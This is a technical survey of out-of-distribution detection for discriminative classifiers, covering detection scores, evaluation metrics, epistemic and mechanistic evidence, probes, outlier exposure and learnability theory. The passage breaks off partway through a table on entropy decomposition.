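# Out-of-distribution detection for discriminative classifiers: epistemic and mechanistic approaches

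## What out-of-distribution detection is, and the two kinds of evidence it can use

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a deployed machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. The task matters most for classifiers, because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its known labels to any input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject a selfie, but without a detector it will label the face as some dish. The same problem is more dangerous in a driving system, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets an object absent from its training data. The name "OOD detection" dates from 2017. By 2023, when Zhang, Yang and colleagues released the benchmark *OpenOOD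 v1.5*, the literature included hundreds of papers, with image classification as the usual test case.

A detector can use epistemic or mechanistic evidence. To get epistemic evidence, it estimates how much the model's training has left unsettled, for instance by checking whether several separately trained copies of the model agree. To get mechanistic evidence, it checks whether the input activates the layers inside one network as familiar inputs do. Both kinds of evidence depend on how a classifier gets from an input to a label.

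### From an input to a label

A discriminative classifier estimates the probability of each label given an input. It does not estimate how likely the input itself is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide such a network into two parts. The feature extractor, which is everything up to the last hidden layer, turns an input $x$ into a vector of activations $h(x)$, the features. A linear layer then computes one number for each of the $K$ known classes, the logit, from a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$:

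$$z_c = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest probability becomes the predicted label:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to one for every possible $x$. The sum covers only the known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these", and picking the largest probability always gives a known label. This is harmless only under the closed-world assumption that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

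The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on differences between logits. In a classifier for cats and dogs, the probability of "cat" depends only on $z_{cat} - z_{dog}$. Training therefore rewards features that tell cats from dogs, and Li and colleagues point out that an airplane sharing some of those features can receive a confident label. Even random noise can receive one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they fed it Gaussian noise, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

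### What counts as out of distribution

The training distribution is a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ over inputs and labels. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from it, and an OOD input comes from some other distribution. Under *semantic shift*, the new distribution includes classes for which the classifier has no label, as with the airplane. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but keep their correct labels. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Semantic shift leaves the classifier with no right answer, and Yang and colleagues describe it as the main target of the field.

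Researchers differ on whether covariate shift makes an input OOD. Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still among the known labels. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, counts dogs that look very unlike the training dogs as OOD. The second usage is closer to the literal meaning of "distribution", but it doesn't settle whether a detector should flag the blurred dog, which depends on what the classifier is for.

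Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one. They call a distribution OOD relative to the training distribution if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some region holds more than $\delta$ of the first distribution's probability and less than any positive $\epsilon$ of the training distribution's. Read literally, this requires the training distribution to put zero probability on that region, so the two distributions cannot overlap. Photographs of cars meet this condition relative to a dataset of animals, but many practical cases do not. For example, if a hospital replaces its scanner, the new machine will produce some images that the old one could also have produced, and no detector can tell which machine those came from.

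The difficulty of detection depends heavily on how far the new inputs lie from the training classes. Near OOD inputs closely resemble those classes, while far OOD inputs hardly resemble them. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues take near OOD images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects. Their far OOD images are digits, textures and scenery. They could not sort datasets by content in this way for ImageNet, because its thousand classes cover so much that almost anything resembles one of them. They instead sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so "near" on ImageNet means little more than "hard for the detectors of the time". In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD datasets had only semantic shift, and far OOD datasets had obvious covariate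 shift as well. Under that definition, a detector can do well on far OOD by responding only to the change in style, not to the new class.

OOD detection differs from outlier detection, which examines a whole collection of observations at once and picks out those that differ markedly from the rest, with no separate training set to define what is normal. A photograph of a very rare breed may be an outlier among dog photographs and still come from the training distribution. If someone sends a cat-dog classifier a thousand photographs of foxes, all of them are OOD, but none need be an outlier within that collection.

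### Four basic scores

Nearly every detector computes a single number for the input, called the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. Three of the standard scores can be computed from the logits alone.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_c p_c$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. A low value is suspicious. The second is the maximum logit, $\max_c z_c$, and again low is suspicious. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, recommended it for classifiers with many similar classes. The third is the energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues introduced as a detection score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020):

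$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, usually 1, and the logarithm is natural. High energy suggests that an input is out-of-distribution, because familiar inputs tend to produce large logits, which make the sum large and the energy low. The sign often causes confusion, and Valdenegro-Toro's notes give the direction backwards.

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives an input logits of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. The maximum softmax probability is 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.936, the maximum logit is 5, and the energy is −log 158.5 = −5.07. Two variations on this input show where the scores lead to different conclusions.

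| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy ($T=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 5 | −5.07 |
| 1, −2, −3 | 0.936 | 1 | −1.07 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 0.495 | 5 | −5.70 |

In the second row every logit has dropped by 4. The softmax probability stays the same, but the other two scores now indicate much more strongly that the input is out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues found a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. In the third row cat and dog both have high, similar logits, so the maximum probability falls by half even though the input may be familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues attribute the weakness of softmax scores on ImageNet to this effect, since probability there spreads over several similar-looking classes.

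Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs, since training pushes energy down on the training data. But adding the same amount to all the logits of a training input leaves its loss unchanged, so the training objective does not determine the level of the energy. Whether familiar inputs end up with lower energy has to be tested empirically.

The fourth score uses the features instead of the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class over the training data, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their own class mean. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

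$$M(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

A large distance suggests that the input is out of distribution. The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. For example, if two uncorrelated directions have variances 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score along the first and 16 along the second. Lee and colleagues motivate the choice by showing that if each class had Gaussian features with a shared covariance, the label probabilities would take exactly the softmax form above. The converse does not hold, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian.

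### AUROC and FPR95

The two most common measures of how well a score works are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input as more likely to be OOD than a random ID input. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a score that separates the two groups perfectly. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

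Suppose a detector ranks ten inputs from 1, the least suspicious, to 10, the most. The five ID inputs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the five OOD inputs rank 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID one. The OOD inputs at 5 and 6 each outrank four ID inputs, and the other three outrank all five, which makes 23 correct pairs and an AUROC of 23/25 = 0.92. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID inputs, which here means all five. Accepting the ID input at 7 means also accepting the OOD inputs at 5 and 6, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. If that ID input had ranked below every OOD input, AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be 0, so this one input changes FPR95 much more than AUROC.

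Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD as the positive class instead, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, that threshold is 5 and the same detector wrongly flags only the ID input at 7, so its FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same one.

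FPR95 and AUROC can disagree on real data too. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as the OOD inputs, Liu and colleagues found that replacing the softmax score with energy cut FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but also lowered AUROC from 0.919 to 0.910. A detector can also have a high AUROC when the classifier is confident on OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise images received an average confidence of 91%, yet AUROC was 0.90 because real digits mostly scored even higher.

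### Epistemic and mechanistic evidence

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which model is right. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as a lack of knowledge about the perfect predictor, for example about a model's parameters. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if we knew the right model. Suppose two cat-dog classifiers differ only in their random starting weights. On one input, both give "cat" a probability of 0.5. On another, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5 both times, but only on the second input do the classifiers disagree, because the training data did not determine a single answer. Epistemic methods measure how much plausible models disagree. They rely on the assumption that training data constrain the models' predictions near the data and leave them free to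 differ elsewhere.

More photographs of cats and dogs will not teach a network about airplanes, so the claim, often made in textbooks, that more data would remove epistemic uncertainty needs qualification for OOD inputs. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point by constructing a case in which no amount of data from the training distribution reduces the uncertainty at a point outside it, while a single label from that point removes it.

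Mechanistic methods measure how a network's processing of an input differs from normal, and they need only one network. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that as images move further from the training distribution, the signal in the later layers tends to shrink and the output tends towards a constant. A detector can measure that shrinkage directly. More recent work looks for outputs produced by abnormal internal processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines "normal" using a trusted set of inputs on which the network is known to behave properly.

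The two kinds of evidence can disagree. Suppose every copy of the cat-dog classifier mistakes the tail fin of an airplane for a pointed ear and outputs "cat" with high probability. An epistemic method would not flag the image because the copies agree, but the features that normally respond to fur and eyes may be barely active, which a mechanistic method could detect. The reverse can happen with a familiar-looking animal from a part of the training data with few examples, where the layers respond at their usual strength but the copies predict different labels.

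"Epistemic" is a standard term with an agreed core meaning, but "mechanistic" is looser and covers several lines of work that developed separately. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word in interpretability research. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim about the network, and a broader one covers any examination of its internals. The other two are cultural and refer to a movement or to the whole field. Most mechanistic detectors are mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. For example, a finding that features shrink on unfamiliar inputs describes the internals but does not show that the shrinkage caused any particular output.

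Scores computed from the outputs of a single network do not fit cleanly into either family. Valdenegro-Toro classifies the maximum class probability as a measure of model uncertainty, but a single network provides no disagreement between models to measure, and the probability also drops for familiar inputs that are ambiguous. Kang and colleagues attribute drops in this probability to a shrinking signal inside the network, but a detector that uses the maximum probability does not measure that signal directly. A low maximum probability alone therefore doesn't show whether the input is an ambiguous cat, an animal the training data barely covered, or an airplane that only weakly activated most of the features. The Mahalanobis score also fits both families, because it is computed from internal activations, yet the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents distance in feature space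 as a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

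## Decide what must be flagged, and check that the classifier can reveal it

A working detector needs a narrower target than "inputs from another distribution." Yang and colleagues define OOD inputs as those to which the model cannot generalize, or to which its owner does not want it to generalize. This definition depends on the user and covers at least four goals: flagging new classes, changed conditions, likely errors, and abnormal processing inside the network.

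### Four goals that conflict

Suppose a cat-dog classifier receives the four photographs below. Each column shows what an ideal detector for that goal would do.

| Photograph and output | New classes | Changed conditions | Likely errors | Abnormal processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fox, labelled "dog" because of its fur and muzzle | Flag | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| A blurred dog, labelled "dog" because of its fur and muzzle | Accept | Flag | Accept | Accept |
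| An ordinary dog with pointed ears, labelled "cat" because of the ears | Accept | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| An ordinary dog on a lawn, labelled "dog" because of the grass | Accept | Accept | Accept | Flag |

An input from a new class always gets a wrong label, so an ideal error detector would catch the fox. It would also catch the dog with pointed ears, even though the dog comes from the training distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that safety monitors should aim to detect errors. In their experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the one that caught the most errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also distinguishes errors from OOD inputs, in the case of aircraft landing,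 because a model can succeed on some OOD inputs and fail on some ID ones.

Abnormal processing matters when the system must reach the correct answer for the right reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the internal features that the output normally relies on are absent. This can happen even when the image looks valid and the output is confident, as with the dog on the lawn. The paper calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope", but Guérin and colleagues use that term for likely errors.

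There is also a good case for flagging some changed conditions. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. Both make the classifiers less accurate, and medical metadata do not record them, so a detector has to find them in the image.

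However, flagging changed conditions can work against training a model to generalize. Developers often train on shifted, recoloured or blurred copies of images so that the output stays the same despite these changes. If this succeeds, a blurred photo of a dog gets the same probabilities as a sharp one, and a detector that uses the probabilities cannot tell them apart. Li and colleagues therefore consider it self-defeating to detect covariate shift from a classifier's predictions. A user who needs both generalization and flagging can train the classifier to ignore blur and use a separate tool to measure it.

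The reverse problem arises when the goal is to flag only new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors relied heavily on covariate shift, so they did well on far OOD images but tended to reject images of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style.

### The "wrong question" argument

Li and colleagues argue that scores from a classifier trained only on the known classes measure the wrong thing for detecting new classes. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, and logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training does nothing to make either score indicate that.

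One experiment shows this for features. A ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, was trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and reached 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not that it is common, because a network trained on one animal class and two vehicle classes needs to learn unusually little about what distinguishes one animal from another.

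Logit scores can fail to separate ID from OOD inputs in two ways. First, familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, each with a valid label. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much more uncertain about these photographs than about other ID images. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the standard thousand, was only about 0.6. Second, unfamiliar inputs can get confident labels. On images of striped textures, all the logit scores they tried performed close to chance.

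They also measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on three OOD datasets. The maximum softmax probability averaged 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) each averaged more than 60%, so a typical detector of this kind misses most OOD images. Results varied widely between models. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit accepted 84.6% of OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 44.8% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained without labels on 142 million images.

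One of their language experiments is less convincing. They tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. FPR95 was at least 95% for every score. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a confident prediction may be correct. Accepting these inputs is a failure only if the goal is to flag changed conditions.

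The right question has a precise form. If a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs in use are OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input $x$ is one of them:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}$$

The training data contain information about $p_{in}$, the density of ID inputs, but none about $p_{out}$, the density of OOD inputs. Even a perfect model of $p_{in}$ can therefore be a poor detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs from one with mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring inputs by their true ID density gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. The resulting AUROC is about 0.86. Flagging the larger numbers instead gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

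So the objection applies to any method that uses only ID data. Classifiers may also discard the information a detector needs. Still, a score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is OOD can rank inputs usefully if it tends to differ between ID and OOD inputs, and users can test whether it does for a particular network.

### Use a probe to find the ceiling

Li and colleagues measured this with what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained to separate ID features from OOD features. It needs examples of OOD inputs, so it is a diagnostic test and not a detector for unknown inputs. The procedure has four steps:

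1. Collect ID inputs and a sample of the OOD inputs that matter, compute their features, and set part of each group aside for testing.
2. Train the linear classifier on the rest, and compute its AUROC on the test features. Call this $A_{probe}$.
3. Compute the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score on the same test features. Call this $A_{maha}$.
4. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. Compute the Mahalanobis score using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and keep the best AUROC. Call this $A_{select}$.

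The detector's shortfall from a perfect score then splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_{maha} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{probe})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{select} - A_{maha})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{probe} - A_{select})}_{\text{other error}}$$

Suppose the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.75, which rises to 0.87 with the best directions, and the probe reaches 0.93. Of the 0.25 shortfall from a perfect AUROC, indistinguishable features account for 0.07, irrelevant features for 0.12 and other error for 0.06. If indistinguishable features account for a large part, the user should change the network, because a new score on the same features will not help much. If irrelevant features account for a large part, the network's features contain the necessary information, but the score gives too much weight to directions that don't matter.

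Li and colleagues found that selecting the best directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet. For the two vision transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the probe. But the best directions depended on the OOD data. For one transformer, choosing 32 directions to detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist's wildlife images.

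Detection improved slowly with model size. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest of twelve models, the probe's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect. The best of six standard scores did worse than the probe, and selecting directions again recovered much of the difference. So a model of this size contains most of the information needed, and the main difficulty is finding it without OOD examples.

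Balachandran (2026) found similar gaps in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, leaving out each of four document types in turn as the new class and retraining a document classifier five times without it. A linear probe trained with OOD examples reached average AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99, while the best of three detectors fitted without such examples reached 0.86 to 0.94. The gap was much larger for a text classifier that had never seen forum posts about Mac hardware, where the probe reached 0.88 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60. A near-perfect probe combined with a detector near or below chance can also be a sign of a faulty benchmark. In one of Balachandran's tests, the supposedly new class was in the training data.

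The gap may arise partly because the Mahalanobis score gives less weight to the directions in which familiar inputs vary most. If new inputs also differ mainly in those directions, the score understates the difference. Li and colleagues found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they moved from the estimated covariance towards the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. On skin photographs, Anthony and colleagues found that the score detected red ink, which resembles the lesions, much better than black ink. They attribute this to colour changes that lie along high-variance directions. Removing those directions reduced the difference in detection between the two inks for several feature-based methods.

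A linear probe does not give a strict upper bound on how well ID and OOD features can be separated. If ID features form a ball and OOD features surround it, no linear boundary separates them, but distance from the centre does. It is therefore worth training a small nonlinear classifier as well and using the better result. The probe may also succeed by exploiting an accidental difference between the ID and OOD datasets, such as in image compression. Its result applies only to the layer and the kind of OOD input tested.

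### Outlier exposure and an "unseen" class

If the classifier lacks information about unfamiliar inputs, an obvious remedy is to supply some during training. Outlier exposure does this by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{ID}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{outlier}\left[\ell(f(x'), u)\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on labelled training data. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every known class the same probability, $u$, on an outlier $x'$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts.

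Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this term, using TIN-597 (images from 597 ImageNet classes) as outliers and setting $\alpha = 0.5$. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class datasets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, and by more than 10% on images of the known classes under changed conditions, including 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, fog and blur. Training with outliers had made the classifier less confident on unusual images in general, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

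Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, observed accuracy losses of about 15% under even slight noise with some leading methods, and proved a theorem that helps explain them. Write $\bar L$ for the average outlier loss on new-class inputs. Its minimum is $\log K$, which it reaches when the predictions are uniform over the $K$ classes. Their result implies:

$$\text{loss under covariate shift} \ge C - \sqrt{2(\bar L - \log K)} - 2d$$

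Here $C$ is a constant that depends on the available models and the two distributions. The term $d$ measures how differently those models can behave on inputs with changed conditions and on inputs from new classes. As outlier exposure pushes $\bar L$ down to $\log K$, the square root shrinks to zero and the lower bound on the loss rises. For example, with ten classes $\log K$ is 2.30, so reducing $\bar L$ from 2.80 to 2.30 raises the lower bound by 1. If $d$ is large, the bound may still be too low to matter. The theorem bounds cross-entropy loss, which rises when the classifier becomes less certain even if its predicted labels stay correct, so the evidence for lost accuracy comes from the experiments.

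The same researchers argue that this trade-off is avoidable. Their method, decoupled uncertainty learning, uses separate kinds of uncertainty for new classes and for noisy versions of known ones, so it can raise the first without raising the second. On standard benchmarks, it achieved the best detection results without reducing accuracy under covariate shift. However, it still needs outliers for training, which may not resemble later inputs.

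Transfer is also the main weakness of adding an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. When they tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, it assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but could not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. Two outlier classes are a very small sample, and a broader one should cover more cases. An extra class makes most sense when the user can list the likely outliers, such as selfies sent to a food classifier.

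### What learning theory rules out and permits

If examples transfer poorly, perhaps a better algorithm could manage without them. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied when this is possible. They call a pair of ID and OOD distributions, mixed in some proportion, a domain $D$. An algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID inputs, knows which domains are possible but not which one it faces, and chooses a classifier from a set $\mathcal{H}$. The classifier must give ID inputs their correct labels and flag OOD inputs. Its risk $R_D$ is its average loss in that domain. OOD detection is *learnable* if one algorithm satisfies, for every possible domain,

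$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In other words, with enough ID data the algorithm must come close to the best available classifier, whatever the OOD inputs turn out to be.

This is impossible if every domain is allowed, for any set $\mathcal{H}$ that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. The main obstacle is overlap. Suppose a hospital's old and new scanners each produce the same kind of image 20% of the time, and images from the new scanner count as OOD. If the new scanner produces 10% of all images, accepting the shared images is better, because only 2% of all images are then wrongly accepted. If it produces 90%, flagging them is better. No algorithm can choose correctly in both cases, because it cannot determine from the training data which one applies.

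Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable across all non-overlapping domains if $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension and contains classifiers that accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in a set can divide into two groups in every possible way. It is finite for standard networks of a fixed size. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. For fully connected networks with softmax or energy scores, detection across all non-overlapping domains becomes learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the theorem guarantees only that some large enough network exists and does not specify its size.

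The positive results require stronger assumptions. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions and inputs lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when a *compatibility condition* holds. This condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single classifier come close to the lowest possible risk on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that could accompany it. Detection is also learnable, with a suitable set of classifiers, when a minimum distance separates ID from OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues formalize far OOD this way. They leave open whether detection is feasible for near OOD, where ID and OOD inputs may overlap.

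Switching from risk to AUROC does not remove the problem. In the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the 2022 definition of learnability, which requires a single bound on the amount of data needed across all domains. They also considered algorithms that eventually succeed in each domain but may need far more data in some than in others. This relaxation allows more positive results, but it still does not make all non-overlapping domains learnable, which disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper.

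| Assumption about ID and OOD inputs | Learnable without a fixed data limit? | Learnable with a fixed data limit? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| More than a fixed distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded size |
| They do not overlap, and the ID or OOD density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded size |
| They do not overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
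| They do not overlap, the ID region is convex, and ID inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if the ID region has a bounded size |

For the second row, a simple nearest-neighbour detector works if OOD inputs always lie more than a known distance $\tau$ from ID inputs. It accepts an input that lies within $\tau$ of a training example and flags any other. This never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly flags fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill in the ID region.

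If a detector uses features, however, the features themselves must be separated. Photographs of cats and dogs differ, but their features overlapped in Li and colleagues' three-class network, so the guarantee would not apply. The probe can partly check this assumption for one kind of OOD input. The theorems also cover the worst case among all permitted domains, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks are more favourable than that.

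### How far broad pretraining helps

The strongest practical reply to the "wrong question" argument is to use features from a network trained on much more than the known classes. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, took features from DINOv3, a family of vision models, without changing the models' weights. They fitted a simplified Mahalanobis score with a single mean and covariance for all the ID data, so it needed no class labels. AUROC rose with model size on three near OOD tests:

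| ID and OOD data | Small model | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 and SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 and NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

The choice of detector also mattered less with the larger model. The average AUROC gap between this score and a more complex one on the two ImageNet-200 tests fell from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one. Language models showed a similar trend. For detecting requests outside an assistant's supported topics, the same simple score's AUROC rose from 0.856 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.903 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

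These results weaken the case that feature-based detection is unworkable, but they fit Li and colleagues' explanation of why it fails. The DINOv3 features do not come from a classifier trained only on the known classes, and the model may have seen many of the supposedly new objects during pretraining. Li and colleagues recommend broad pretraining, though they do not think it solves the problem. Among 54 models they tested, those whose pretraining data included ImageNet-21K did much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, which are drawn from that larger collection.

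Further training on the known classes can undo some of the benefit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared six pretrained models and found that unmodified DINOv2 features worked best. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets. Fine-tuning can also change which score works best. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features from the usual Mahalanobis distance, which should cancel directions that carry little information about class. Li and colleagues found that it brought little or no benefit for vision transformers trained on ImageNet. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found consistent improvements on NINCO, with the largest for pretrained models without ImageNet fine-tuning.

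Pretraining helps less when the pretraining data didn't cover the task. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images, includes a task with almonds. On that task, three detectors based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, generally did worse than specialized detectors. CLIP also classified the known classes less well. A user with a specialized task can run the probe on a pretrained model's features before building a detector on them, since the probe doesn't require retraining the model.

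## Measure epistemic uncertainty

An epistemic score requires a way to produce multiple models and a formula for how much they disagree. Some methods that need less compute are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network.

### Split the predictive entropy

Suppose $M$ models give an input the label probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$. In Bayesian terms, the models are samples from the posterior over the parameters $\theta$ given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The entropy of a prediction is

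$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c$$

It is zero when one label has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ labels are equally likely. The entropy of the average prediction, $H(\bar p)$, measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves the part due to disagreement:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \log p_{m,c} - \sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

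Because $\bar p_c$ is the average of the $p_{m,c}$, the last sum equals $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \log \bar p_c$. The two terms then combine:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \log \frac{p_{m,c}}{\bar p_c}$$

The right-hand side is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the models from their mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models give the same probabilities. It is also the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the parameters, which is how much learning the label would be expected to reveal about which model is right. The full split is therefore

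$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here are three cases for two cat-dog classifiers, in nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural):

| Predictions for (cat, dog) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
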